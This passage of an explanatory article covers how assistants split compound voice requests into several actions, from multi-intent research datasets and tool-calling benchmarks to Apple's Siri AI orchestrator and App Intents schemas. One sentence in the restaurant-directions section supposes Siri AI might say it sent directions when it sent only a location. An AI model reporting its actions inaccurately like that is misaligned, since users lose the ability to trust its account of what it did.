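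eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* (2026) called the dispute ongoing the day after the announcement, and Digital Watch's *Apple delays Siri AI rollout on iOS and iPadOS in EU* reported that talks were continuing. Apple said in June that it had no timeline, and EU users were still waiting when the new languages arrived in October.

The restriction also prevents developers in the EU from testing Siri AI features for their apps on iOS, iPadOS or watchOS. In November, Apple announced that "any developer" could now connect an app. Tsai quotes Rui Carmo, who found the announcement "vaguely insulting".

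Siri AI is not available on any device in China. Apple said in June that it was working through regulatory requirements there and gave no date, and there is no launch announcement among its newsroom headlines up to mid-November.

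## How does software find several commands in one sentence?

To carry out a compound request, software has to work out how many commands it contains, which words belong to each, and whether any command needs another's result. Researchers spent years training programs to do this with fixed lists of intents. Developers now usually give the whole request to a language model, which writes a tool call for each action.

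### Why splitting at "and" doesn't work

The obvious approach is to cut the sentence at every "and" and treat each piece as a command. Ordinary speech defeats it in several ways:

- "And" can join items or be part of a name. "Play Florence and the Machine" is one command, while "Add macaroni and cheese to my shopping list" could mean one item or two.
- Commands can share a verb. "Turn off the radio and the heating" needs two actions, but "the heating" is not a command by itself.
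- Commands can share a time. With "Set an alarm and book a taxi for seven", the user may want both at seven, or may want to get up well before the taxi arrives.
- A pronoun can refer to an earlier part of the sentence. In "Text Priya about her sister's party and then call her", the last "her" could be either woman.
- "Then", "if" and "when" set an order or a condition. "Text Anna when I get home" is a single command for later. "If it rains on Saturday, cancel the picnic" includes a command that the software may never need to carry out.

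People also leave out whatever seems obvious to them. *CREAD* (2021), a paper on filling such gaps, gives the example "Okay, stream and save to my playlist under Relaxing." Neither verb has an object, so the software has to work out from the earlier conversation that the user means Beethoven's Moonlight Sonata and supply it to both commands.

Some requests have no "and" where software could split them. *BlendX* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "play my 88 keys playlist add another song to my 88 keys playlist". This looks clumsy in writing, but a speaker could easily mark the break with a pause that speech recognition then loses.

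It is unclear how often people make compound requests. *AGIF* (Qin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2019 finding that 52% of the examples in an internal Amazon dataset had more than one intent, and later researchers have repeated the figure many times. *MAC-SLU* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower share. Of about 20,500 Chinese commands spoken in cars, only 15% had two or more intents, or 21% if commands with no labelled intent are excluded.

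Neither figure is a good guide to what people would say to Siri AI. Amazon may have chosen its examples for a particular purpose, and drivers adapt to the assistant they have. Drivers will probably stop making compound requests if their car has misunderstood a few.

### From one label to several

In the earlier Siri's Domain Chooser, the probabilities had to add up to 1. A simple way to allow several intents is to drop that rule, so that a high score for "play music" no longer lowers the score for "get weather". Qin and colleagues gave each intent its own score between 0 and 1 and accepted every intent that scored above 0.5. If five intents score 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the software accepts the first, third and fourth.

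The cutoff is a weak point because a slightly different value can add or remove a command. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the alternatives. Some systems predict intents for each word and accept any intent predicted for more than half the words, but this can miss a very short command next to a long one. Others first predict the number of commands and then take that many of the most likely intents. If the predicted number is wrong, the list of intents will be too.

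The software also has to attach each detail to the right intent. In an example from Qin and colleagues, "happy birthday" is a song to play and "deepwater bonaire" is a place whose weather the user wants. Earlier programs gave every word the same blend of all the intents in the sentence, so they could easily mistake the place for a song. Qin and colleagues' program, AGIF, links each word to every intent it has found and weights each link, so "happy birthday" can have a strong link to playing music and a weak one to the weather.

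A flat list of intents still can't show that one action sits inside another. *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations* (2018) uses a tree for this. Its example, "Driving directions to the Eagles game", requires the software to find the game before it can find the route. In simple notation, the tree is:

```
get_directions(destination = get_event(name = "Eagles game"))
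```

*Conversational Semantic Parsing for Dialog State Tracking* (2020) applies the idea to whole conversations. One complete intent can be a parameter of another, even if the two belong to different domains. When the user refers back to an earlier detail, the software copies the matching branch of the tree.

These trees come close to representing chained commands, but the programs that produce them have the same limitation as the rest of this research. Wu and colleagues note that most models learn a fixed set of labels, and that changing the set can require expensive retraining. This is a serious drawback on a phone, where people regularly install new apps.

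### Why the test sentences were too easy

Researchers had few compound requests to test their programs on, so Qin and colleagues made some. They took sentences from two older collections, ATIS (questions about flights) and SNIPS (commands for a voice assistant), and joined ones with different intents using "and" and similar words. About 30% of the resulting examples have one intent, 50% have two and 20% have three. Most later work in the field uses these two new sets, MixATIS and MixSNIPS.

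AGIF found all the intents in 75.8% of the MixATIS examples and 96.5% of the MixSNIPS ones. It got every intent and every detail right in only 44.5% and 76.4% of them, respectively. An example fails if even one detail is wrong, and the flight questions in MixATIS contain many cities, dates, times and airlines.

Later programs did better. The best MixATIS result in Wu and colleagues' survey is 66.7%, from a system built on Meta's Llama 2 language model. But a leading program gets 89.3% of the original, single-command ATIS sentences completely right, so the joined sentences are harder. *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compared three programs and found that all became less accurate as the number of intents rose.

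Even so, the joined sentences are easier than natural speech. Yoon and colleagues point out that the sentences use only four connectives: "and", "and then", "and also" and a comma. The comma appears only in examples with three commands. A program can therefore learn to count the commands without understanding the sentence.

To see whether programs were doing this, Yoon and colleagues made a more varied set of sentences. They used more connectives, left some out, dropped repeated words and put in pronouns, as in "play my 88 keys playlist and add another song to it". A program called TFMN, trained on the old SNIPS examples, found all the intents in 95.7% of similar sentences but in only 52.5% of the new ones. Another program, SLIM, had a smaller drop, from 96.0% to 93.5%.

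The difference probably arises because TFMN begins by predicting the number of commands, where counting "and"s would help most, while SLIM scores each intent separately. When Yoon and colleagues trained TFMN on the varied sentences, it recovered to 94.9%. So the main problem was that its original training sentences all followed the same few patterns.

The joined sentences are also strange. Li and Zhu quote a request to add Sara Hickman to a playlist "and then will the weather be stormy in aurora". They built new datasets by having a language model choose sentences that could plausibly follow each other, although in one of the improved examples a user still wants to eat "in 19 hours" and know the weather "in 1 minute". Their program got 71.5% of the new flight examples completely right, compared with 53.4% on MixATIS. The unrelated topics may therefore make the old examples harder, even though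 the predictable connectives make them easier.

The most important gap for an assistant like Siri AI is that the commands in these sets rarely depend on each other, as Wu and colleagues note. A good score on MixSNIPS is some evidence that a program could handle Bloomberg's weather, appointment and message request, but no evidence that it could find a photo, edit it and send it to someone.

### What language models changed

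Language models did not immediately do better at this kind of labelling. Peng and colleagues asked several of them to label commands using a list of the intents and details that people mention in cars. The best, Qwen3-32B, labelled only 14.4% of the commands entirely correctly, even with ten worked examples. After extra training on thousands of such commands, a smaller model in the same family reached 60.7%.

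Those scores make the models look worse than they were, because many of the errors were harmless, such as "window" where the label was "car window". Inconsistency was a more serious problem. Chen and Chen (2026) found in *SFL-MTSC* that the same model could connect intents and details differently from one attempt to the next, especially when a request had several intents. They improved the results by running the model several times and keeping the parts that matched across attempts.

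Mishearing is a bigger problem than either. The 60.7% score was for accurate written text. When Peng and colleagues used speech recognition that got 3.6% of the characters wrong, the score fell to 47.2%, and with 10.4% wrong it fell to 35.5%. A misheard name or place makes a command wrong even if the model divides the sentence correctly.

Tool calls avoid the need for a separate set of labels. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, built an Android assistant that works in a typical way:

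1. The software gives the model the user's request, the current date and time, and a list of available actions. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters that the action takes.
2. The model writes one or more tool calls.
3. Ordinary software reads the calls and runs the actions. The model itself only writes text.
4. The results go back to the model, which writes a reply for the user.

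In more elaborate systems, the model can write further calls at step 4. Either way, the software doesn't have to split the sentence beforehand. The model can use the whole request, the action descriptions and what it learned in training, so it may well recognize Florence and the Machine as a band. A developer can add a new action by describing it, without retraining the model, though small models don't work well with actions that weren't in their training data.

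### Parallel calls, sequential calls and the dependency graph

Tool calls are **parallel** if none depends on another's result, and **sequential** if a later call uses an earlier one's result. Independent commands lead to parallel calls, and chained commands lead to sequential calls. But a single command, such as "When is Mom's flight landing?", can also require sequential calls.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) represents the calls in a request as a **dependency graph**. Each call is a point, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second needs the first one's result. The arrows can't form a loop, because two calls that each needed the other's result could never start. A call can start once every call with an arrow pointing to it has finished.

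Suppose that on Thursday 11 June 2026 a user says, "Check Saturday's weather, put a picnic in my calendar at noon and text Anna that I'm running late." With invented names for the actions, the model might write:

```
A: get_weather(place = "current location", date = "2026-06-13")
B: create_event(title = "Picnic", start = "2026-06-13 12:00")
C: send_message(to = "Anna", text = "I'm running late")
```

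The model has already had to interpret a good deal. It has turned "Saturday" into a date, which requires today's date. It has also put the picnic on Saturday, which is a sensible guess, but the user mentioned Saturday only in connection with the weather.

This graph has three points and no arrows, so all three actions can start at once. If checking the weather takes two seconds and the other actions take one second each, running them together takes two seconds instead of four.

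Now suppose the user ends with "text Anna the forecast" instead. Calls A and B stay the same, but C changes:

```
C: send_message(to = "Anna", text = [forecast from A])

A → C
B
```

The message now has to wait for the forecast, while the appointment can still go ahead separately. The total becomes three seconds, two for the forecast and one for the message. The total time depends on the slowest chain in the graph, however many other calls there are.

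The software can fill in the missing text in two ways. It can replace a placeholder written by the model, as above, with the result. This works well for something like a link, which can go straight into a message. It can also give the result to the model and have it write the message, which takes another run of the model. This is usually better for a forecast, which may arrive as a table of temperatures and rain probabilities.

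A command can refer to an earlier one without depending on its result. If the user asks to schedule a picnic for noon and then says, "Text Anna the time of the picnic," the model can write "noon" immediately because the time is already in the request. If the user instead asks for the picnic to go in the first free hour on Saturday, the software has to check the calendar before it can tell Anna the time.

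The order of calls can also matter when no result passes between them. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's assistant can turn on the flashlight and take a picture. The camera doesn't use a result from the flashlight, so a graph based only on results would let both actions start together, and the photo might be dark. The graph also needs an arrow between these two calls, but the software can't add it without some information about flashlights and cameras.

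Arrows alone can't represent a condition. With "If it's dry on Saturday, put a picnic in my calendar and text Anna", the software has to check the forecast before either action, then decide whether to run them. It must also decide whether "if it's dry" applies to the message as well as the picnic. Most people would probably assume that it does.

A model can work through a graph one call at a time, but running it again after every action is slow and expensive. *An LLM-Tool Compiler for Fused Parallel Function Calling* (2024) describes a way to group actions so that the model can request several in one run. This saves time and money because the model runs less often, even if the actions don't run at the same time.

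*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) goes further by having the model plan the whole graph in advance. OpenAI's parallel calling at the time planned only the actions that could start immediately. In an example with some searches followed by two rounds of arithmetic, the new method needed one run of the model, compared with three for OpenAI's. It also cost 2.57 times less in one test. However, the model has to get the plan right before it has seen any results.

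### How well models write several calls

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard is the best-known test of tool calls. According to *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, it compares a call's structure with a correct answer, so it can cover thousands of actions without running each one. Some of its tests need several independent calls for a single request.

But its overall score is a poor measure of how well a model handles compound requests. LLM Reference's *BFCL* gives the current weights as 40% for tasks such as searching the web and using memory, 30% for longer conversations and 10% for each of three other groups. Two of the 10% groups test single requests, and only some of those tests need more than one call. The top score of 77.5 in LLM Reference's October 2026 list could therefore belong to a model that handles compound requests very well or only moderately.

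The separate parts of the test are more useful. Popescu and colleagues ran an earlier version on three sizes of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also used NESTful, a test in which later calls need the results of earlier ones. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | One call | Several independent calls to different actions | Chained calls (NESTful) |
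|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.8% | 81.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 88.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 89.5% | 34.5% |

Bloomberg's weather, appointment and message request belongs in the middle column, where even these fairly small models do well. Chained calls are much harder for them, though some of the drop must come from NESTful's use of unfamiliar actions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.98 out of 1 for picking the right actions but 0.77 for their parameters, and it wrote the complete sequence correctly in only a quarter of the tasks.

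That fits a 2026 research survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, which concludes that models often fail by getting the dependencies between actions wrong, even when each action is a reasonable choice.

A model that writes single calls well may still fail when a request needs several. Popescu and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-4B that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained it on a general collection of tool calls. It then got 94.3% of the single-call tests right, but only 2.5% of the tests that needed several calls to the same action. The version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions got 87.5% of those several-call tests right. The ability to write several calls seems to depend heavily on training.

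*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models with more realistic tools. It used 1,228 working tools for areas such as travel, weather, email and music, and 5,670 requests, most of which needed three to ten tools. Some requests needed parallel calls and others sequential ones. Each parallel task came in two versions, one that stated plainly what to do and one that only hinted at it. For example, the direct version might say to sort hotels by review score, and the indirect one might ask for "hotels with good record".

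Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose exactly the right tools for 85% of the direct parallel requests and 81% of the sequential ones, but only 44% of the indirect parallel ones. Anthropic's Claude 4 scored almost the same, at 85%, 82% and 45%. Vague wording lowered these models' scores much more than chaining did. Both companies have since released far stronger models, so the scores are out of date.

Every model that He and colleagues examined did worse on longer requests, and performance fell most when the number of tools rose from three to five. Models confused similar tools, such as two music searches, or called tools that the request didn't need. They also chose tools by description without checking whether the parameters fitted.

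A phone full of apps may also offer more actions, or tools, than a model can conveniently process. A common solution is to search for the tools whose descriptions best match the request and give the model only those. In tests by He and colleagues, this worked for direct requests but not for indirect ones. The search found fewer than 60% of the tools needed, and Claude 4's score fell from 45% to about 3%. Searching again before each step raised the score to 47%.

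Test scores can be wrong, because a test can fail a model that did the job in an unexpected way or pass one that didn't do it. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), people reviewed disputed results from the Berkeley test and three others to see whether the user had got what they wanted. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's results include a clear case of a test failing a model that did the job.

### Models small enough for a phone

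Rezagholizadeh and Samiee used FunctionGemma, a Google model with 270 million weights, about a thirtieth the size of Qwen3-8B. They trained it to handle 15 phone actions, including sending a text, taking a picture and changing the brightness, using about 9,500 conversations written by a larger model. Roughly a third of the requests needed more than one call, such as "check battery and take a screenshot".

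FunctionGemma wrote completely correct calls for 29.3% of the test requests before the training and 76.5% after it. The remaining errors were all minor, and the phone's software could correct them. Most were a missing yes-or-no setting with an obvious default. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee allowed for these corrections, the score was 100%.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The test has much the same weakness as MixSNIPS because the same larger model wrote both the practice and test requests, so FunctionGemma may have learned only one way of phrasing them. With only 15 actions, there are also few chances for error, and no action obviously needs another's result.

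Small models can also be very narrow. Google had already trained a version of FunctionGemma for about seven kinds of phone task. A few of these, such as sending email and switching the flashlight on or off, are also among the 15 actions, but Google's version scored only 17.2% on the test of the 15, worse than the version without that training. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee then trained a model on both sets. It still scored 76.5% on their own test. On Google's test it scored 82.3%, compared with 90.3% for Google's version.

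Small differences in wording can also make a command fail. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) describes HammerBench, a test of phone assistants that includes incomplete requests, users who change their minds and indirect references. Models often failed the test by getting a parameter's name wrong. If the parameter is called "recipient" and the model writes "contact", the software may reject the call even though the model has identified the right person.

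A different design, in which a model runs the same layers several times before writing each word, may help with chained calls. Popescu and colleagues mainly studied models of this kind, which can do more computation without being larger. One with 2.6 billion weights solved 37.1% of the NESTful tasks, slightly more than Qwen3-8B. In one example, a smaller model invented an action and left out the second call when it ran its layers once. When it ran them three times, it wrote both calls and connected them correctly.

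Extra computation takes time, though, and even a very small model can be slow on a phone. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee tried their assistant on a Google Pixel 8 Pro, a phone from 2023, and a request took about 13 seconds. The model took nine seconds to write the calls, the phone took two to run them, and the reply took another two. The assistant ran on the phone's general-purpose processor, so a chip designed for AI might be considerably faster.

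## How does Siri AI carry out several actions from one request?

In Siri AI, language models choose the actions and apps carry them out. The **system orchestrator** coordinates each request among the models, the user's data and the apps. Apple has described each of these parts but has said much less about how the orchestrator moves from one action to the next.

### What the orchestrator can draw on

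Craig Federighi explained the design to journalists on 8 June, and 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes his talk at length. According to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), speech recognition first turns the request into text. The orchestrator then builds a prompt (the text that a language model receives) and sends it to one of Apple's models.

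The orchestrator has several sources of information and actions:

- The **App Toolbox** is the on-device collection of app actions. According to Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a presentation for developers, it identifies the features across apps that could serve a request.
- The **Spotlight semantic index** covers personal content such as messages, emails and photos. Spotlight is the search feature on Apple's devices, and "semantic" means that the software can search by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for messages about movies can find one that mentions only a film's title.
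- **Onscreen context** is what the user is looking at when making the request.
- Apple's World Knowledge Service provides information for questions about current events and other general facts.

Apple says the semantic index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device. But the language model may run on a server, so the orchestrator presumably picks out the messages and actions that look relevant and puts only those in the prompt.

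Siri AI may need to select which app actions to include in a prompt even when the model runs on the phone. At the Apple Intelligence Group Lab, a question-and-answer session during WWDC, Apple (2026) told developers that its on-device model can handle 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and its server model about 32,000. Those limits apply to developers' own use of the models, but if Siri AI has similar limits, descriptions of hundreds of app actions wouldn't all fit in one prompt.

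Apple hasn't explained how the selection works. A mistake at that stage would be hard to correct later, because a model can't call an action it hasn't been given. A study by He and colleagues found that a single search missed many of the necessary tools when a request was vague. A compound request requires the search to find more actions, so one of its commands could fail before the model processes the request.

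### Five models

iOS 27 uses the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which Apple describes as a family of five:

| Model | Where it runs | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | 3 billion weights | General on-device work |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | 20 billion weights, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Expressive voices, better dictation, images |
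| AFM 3 Cloud | Server | Not given | General server work, with an emphasis on speed |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Server | Not given | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Server | Not given | "Agentic tool use" and complex reasoning |

Agentic tool use generally means a model works towards a goal through a series of tool calls, using the result of each to choose the next. Chained commands need this ability, so AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the most likely of the five to handle them.

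Giving this work to a large model makes sense, because the small Qwen3 models that Popescu and colleagues tested were much worse at chained calls than at independent ones. AFM 3 Core is in the same size range, though models of similar size can differ considerably in ability.

AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, more than most models that run on a phone. The device keeps them all in storage and loads only the groups that suit the request into working memory. The model chooses these groups at the start and changes them only periodically. Similar models usually choose new groups for every token, but copying weights out of storage that often would be too slow.

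A request with several actions doesn't necessarily go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Federighi said the device can process some Siri requests by itself, and the orchestrator uses servers for more sophisticated ones. According to Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, the aim is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. A request to set a timer and add a reminder might therefore stay on the phone, while a request to find, edit and send a photo might go to a server.

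The split may also vary between phones. TechRadar names AFM 3 Core Advanced as the on-device model for Siri requests, but the iPhone 16 and several other phones that support Siri AI don't have it. Those phones must rely on AFM 3 Core or use the servers more.

Apple's published evaluations are little help in judging compound requests, because its overview of the models includes no figure for how often they choose the right actions or complete a chain of them. In a comparison of written answers, human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. Overall satisfaction was about 10% higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud. The graders looked at qualities such as truthfulness and whether the model followed instructions.

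The server models run on **Private Cloud Compute**. Apple says this system processes requests without storing personal data or letting anyone, including Apple, see it. Outside researchers can check the system. Google worked with Apple on all five models, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. But Federighi said that Siri AI doesn't use Google's assistant software or the models Google provides to its own customers.

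### How an app becomes usable

Siri AI can control an app only if the app's developer has used App Intents to describe its actions and the parameters they need. An **app entity** describes a piece of content, such as a message, contact or calendar event, and its important properties.

Developers could describe the same action in many different ways, so Apple also provides **App Schemas**, predefined descriptions of common actions and content. A messaging app can match its own "send" function to Apple's schema for sending a message, which has parameters for the recipient and text. Siri AI fills in those parameters from the user's words and passes them to the app, so the user doesn't need to learn a set phrase.

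In *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, Niemeyer (2026) demonstrates this with UnicornChat, a sample app for messaging imaginary unicorns. After adopting the schema for sending messages, he asks Siri to message a unicorn called Glow, and Siri sends the message without opening the app.

When the developer next builds the app, Apple's programming software reports an error because the app has an action for sending messages but none for drafting them. The app won't build until it has both, because Siri may need to show the user a draft before sending it.

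UnicornChat also returns the sent message to the system as an entity, a form that software can identify and use. This would be useful in a chain, where a later action needs the earlier one's result. If an app returned only "Done", Siri AI would have confirmation that the action had succeeded but no result to pass to the next action.

#### Finding the right item

Before Siri AI can message Glow, it has to match the name to a contact in the app. If the developer has added the app's contacts to the semantic index, Siri AI can search for the name there. The index also helps with descriptions, such as "the messages with Flare about movies".

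An app can receive the user's words and do the search itself if its content is too large to index, is kept on a server or changes too often. Niemeyer says this gives the developer full control but loses the system's ability to search by meaning. A vague description may therefore work in one app and fail in another, which is a particular problem when one request involves both.

Cancio (2026) explains in *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence* that Siri can read text on the screen but can't act on the items shown unless the app links them to entities. For example, Siri might be able to read the titles in a list of songs but not play the third one. It also might not be able to name the artist if the name isn't on the screen.

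#### Which kinds of action have schemas

Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 areas in which an app can work with Siri: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders and search. Eight others, including web browsers and spreadsheets, have schemas that work only in Shortcuts.

The list includes calendar and messages but not weather, so it covers only part of Bloomberg's example of a weather check, an appointment and a message. Siri AI can presumably get a forecast from Apple's own services, so the request could still work, but another company's weather app has no schema for providing one.

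Ride booking, payments and restaurant reservations have no area of their own either, though SiriKit covered them. Developers of those apps can use the general search schema, but it does much less than an action that books a ride or a table.

### How content moves between apps

Niemeyer describes requests that begin in one app and end in another, such as emailing his wife a reply from a unicorn. The first app has to provide the reply in a form the email app can use. Developers do this with Transferable, a tool that lets an app offer the same item in several formats. A message with a picture, for instance, might be available as text, a file or a photo.

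In *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework*, Mehrabi (2026) shows why the format matters. He built a shortcut that takes a nearby landmark from a travel app and emails it to a friend. When he wanted directions to the landmark instead, Maps couldn't use what the travel app provided because Maps needed an address or coordinates. Transferable had previously worked with files and similar data.

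The new systems let apps pass structured information to each other. Mehrabi's travel app now exports the landmark as a "place descriptor", which includes its name and coordinates, and Maps opens with directions. Apps can pass on details about people in a similar way, and the receiving app can look for a matching contact or create a new one.

Developers decide what their apps will export and accept, so two apps that each work well with Siri AI may still be unable to exchange some content. In Apple's *App Intents & Siri Q&A* (2026), a developer described trying to get Siri to copy an image from the screen into an app. The developer had adapted a schema for adding photos to an album, but Siri repeatedly said it couldn't do this and suggested importing the image through the app. This was one person's experience with an early test version, and the schema may have been a poor fit.

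### How long an action can take

An action normally has 30 seconds to finish, whether it starts from Siri, Shortcuts or another part of the system. That is enough to create an appointment, but Mehrabi found that uploading large photos could take longer, so the action kept failing.

Apple's new systems let developers mark an action as long-running, so that it can continue past 30 seconds as long as it reports its progress. The user sees that progress in a status display with a stop button. Developers can also have the app clean up, for example by deleting a partly uploaded file, if the user or the system stops the action.

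The system usually loads the details of every item before an action begins, which made tagging many photos slow in Mehrabi's app. When he changed the action to receive only the photos' identifiers, tagging 1,000 of them was almost instant. The same change could speed up a request to find all the photos from a holiday and put them in an album.

The 30-second limit applies to each action, so a request with several actions can presumably take longer. It is less clear what happens when a later command needs the result of a long-running action. If someone asks Siri AI to upload a video and text Anna the link, the link may not exist for several minutes. In the *App Intents* forum thread, a developer asked about delayed results. Mehrabi explains how a slow action can keep running, but not whether Siri AI waits for it before continuing the request.

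### Directions, then a message

Suppose a friend has recommended a restaurant in a text message, and the user says, "Get directions to the restaurant and send them to Priya." Apple has not published a full example of Siri AI handling this request. The table shows which parts of the process Apple has described and which are inferred.

| Step | Documented by Apple | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transcription | Speech recognition turns the request into text. | None |
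| 2. Building the prompt | The orchestrator writes a prompt for the model. | The prompt includes the relevant maps and message actions. |
| 3. Choosing the model | The orchestrator chooses between the device and the servers. | It sends this request to AFM 3 Cloud Pro. |
| 4. Finding the place and the contact | Siri AI can find a recommendation in a message and match a name to a contact. | It does both before starting the first action. |
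| 5. Calling the maps action | Siri AI can use navigation actions. | The model calls one as the first of two linked actions. |
| 6. Passing on the result | Apps can export content to other apps. | Maps returns something that a message can carry. |
| 7. Drafting the message | Messaging apps can provide actions for drafting and sending. | The model puts the result from Maps in the draft. |

With invented names for the actions and the restaurant, the two tool calls might look like this:

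```
A: get_directions(to = "Luigi's")
B: draft_message(to = "Priya", content = [directions from A])

A → B
```

There is good evidence that Siri AI can do step 4. One of Apple's examples is finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. If there are several people called Priya, Siri may ask which one the user means. It can also learn from the user's habits which messaging app to use for a particular person, if the app reports the user's sent messages to the system.

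iDrop News' *Meet Siri AI* describes Apple's WWDC demonstration, where steps 4 and 5 also appeared together. Mike Rockwell asked for the location of a concert venue, then had Siri find the new address of a friend called Jeff, which was only in a message Jeff had sent. Rockwell then asked for directions to the venue with a stop at Jeff's place.

Siri had to use an earlier result to plan the route, as it would in a chain. But Rockwell had already divided the task into three separate requests and put them in order. With a compound request, the model also has to divide the task and order its parts.

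Step 6 is the weakest part of the trace because Mehrabi's example sends a place to Maps, while here Maps has to provide something for another app. His example also ran as a shortcut whose actions he had arranged himself.

Maps may not provide directions in a form that Siri AI can pass to another app. The navigation actions that Cancio mentions include starting a navigation session and adding a stop to it. A session guides the person holding the phone, and Siri AI can't put it in a message.

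Siri AI could avoid the difficulty by sending Priya the restaurant's location instead of directions. That might be more useful to her, since the user's directions start from wherever the user is. But if Priya is at the user's home and needs directions from there, she would get only the location, and Siri AI might still report that it had sent the directions.

Bloomberg's request involving the weather, an appointment and a message doesn't need step 6, so Siri AI could handle it quite well even if it often had trouble with the directions.

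### What Apple tells developers about chaining

Apple's developer material explains how to prepare an app's actions, but not how Siri AI combines them. A developer asked about this in the *App Intents* thread, and also asked whether an app could offer Siri AI a single conversational entry point instead of a list of separate actions. Neither question had been answered as of June 2026.

At the Group Lab, someone asked whether an app could act as its own orchestrator and control other apps, or whether actions across apps still had to go through Siri or Shortcuts. An engineer replied that Apple's system orchestrator can now take actions from many apps. The rest of the answer was mostly about privacy. Content that an app adds to the semantic index is available to the system but not to other apps, and developers use Transferable to control what they share.

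The engineer didn't explicitly say no, but according to Apple's written summary of the session, "apps don't drive each other directly". A travel app, for example, can't use App Intents to get a route from Maps and then have Messages send it. But it can offer its own actions, and Apple's orchestrator can combine them with actions from other apps.

A reasonable privacy argument for this design is that an app that could freely call other apps' actions might read or send things without the user realising. But the design also makes people depend on Apple's orchestrator to understand requests involving several apps. If the orchestrator handles a particular combination badly, no app developer can replace it with a better one.

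Apple hasn't told developers whether the model plans all the actions in advance or chooses each one after receiving the previous result. It also hasn't given a maximum number of actions for one request.

Niemeyer comes closest to a general account, saying that onscreen awareness and content transfer together make "multi-step experiences" possible. His examples include texting his wife her plane ticket, a single command that requires Siri AI to find the ticket and put it in a message.

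An example in the *Platforms State of the Union* joins two verbs with "and" but needs only one action from the app. The presenter asks Siri to send Kevin the photo on the screen "and say" that Rachel got them some paper. Both verbs describe a single message, so the app can handle the request as one action with several parameters, including the photo and the text.

#### Testing a chain

Apple's developer tools also make it easier to test single actions than chains. A new framework, AppIntentsTesting, can run an app's actions and check the results without involving Siri. For a complete test that includes language, onscreen content and other apps, Niemeyer tells developers to try the app with Siri itself.

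Another new tool, the Evaluations framework, can check whether a model made the right calls in the right order and with the right values. Apple said at the Group Lab that this check needs a transcript from a language model session the developer has set up. The check is useful for an assistant inside an app, but it doesn't give the developer a record of Siri AI's decisions.

This makes problems with compound requests hard to investigate. If a user asks Siri to send someone directions and the message arrives without a link, the fault could be in the model's tool calls, the format the maps app exported or how the messaging app received it. Each developer can test their own app's part, and only Apple can see how the orchestrator connected the apps.

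### What Siri AI can't reach

Siri AI carries out commands through the actions that apps declare. Apple's material doesn't describe it opening an app and tapping buttons as a person would. Siri AI can therefore complete only the parts of a compound request for which apps provide actions.

In the first releases of iOS 27, full Siri AI integration required a schema as well as a declared action. A developer called quasistoic summarised what Apple's engineers had said in zulfishah's forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* (2026). Siri AI could find an app's content without a schema, but it could act only in the areas Apple had defined.

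One example in the thread is a sample hiking app from Apple. Its trails don't fit any of those areas, so Siri AI had no schema for an action such as choosing a trail. In another thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a developer wanted people to be able to say, "Set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4," but couldn't find a suitable schema either.

Suppose the owner of that speaker also asked Siri AI to play some jazz and text Anna to come over. Music and messages have schemas, so Siri AI could do those parts, but the owner would still have to adjust the bass in the speaker's app. A missing action would cause more problems in a chain of commands.

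Developers had two partial alternatives. One was an App Shortcut, which makes an action available through phrases that the developer writes. An Apple engineer in the *Adopting AppIntents* thread said an app could offer up to 10 actions this way. But people would again have to say something close to one of those phrases, which leaves little room for adding other commands.

App Shortcuts might also allow some follow-up requests. A developer with a shoe shop app asked whether Siri could show a list of shoes and then add "the third one" to the user's favourites. Someone not identified as an Apple employee replied in the forum thread *Can custom App Intents support multi-turn Siri follow-ups...?* that this could work to a limited extent if the first action was an App Shortcut.

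The other option was the general search schema. One of Apple's engineers gave the example of asking Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app. Siri opens the app's search, and the user continues the order there. If the user also asked Siri AI to text Anna the delivery date, it would have no date to send, because the user would not have bought the bicycle yet.

Quasistoic suggested a more elaborate solution, in which a developer could put an AI agent inside an app and present it to Siri AI as someone to message. Siri AI would send the agent an instruction through the messaging schema, and the agent would carry it out using the app's own functions. Quasistoic hadn't tested the idea, and it would require developers to build their own assistant just to make their apps work properly with Apple's.

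### Why Apple chose fixed schemas

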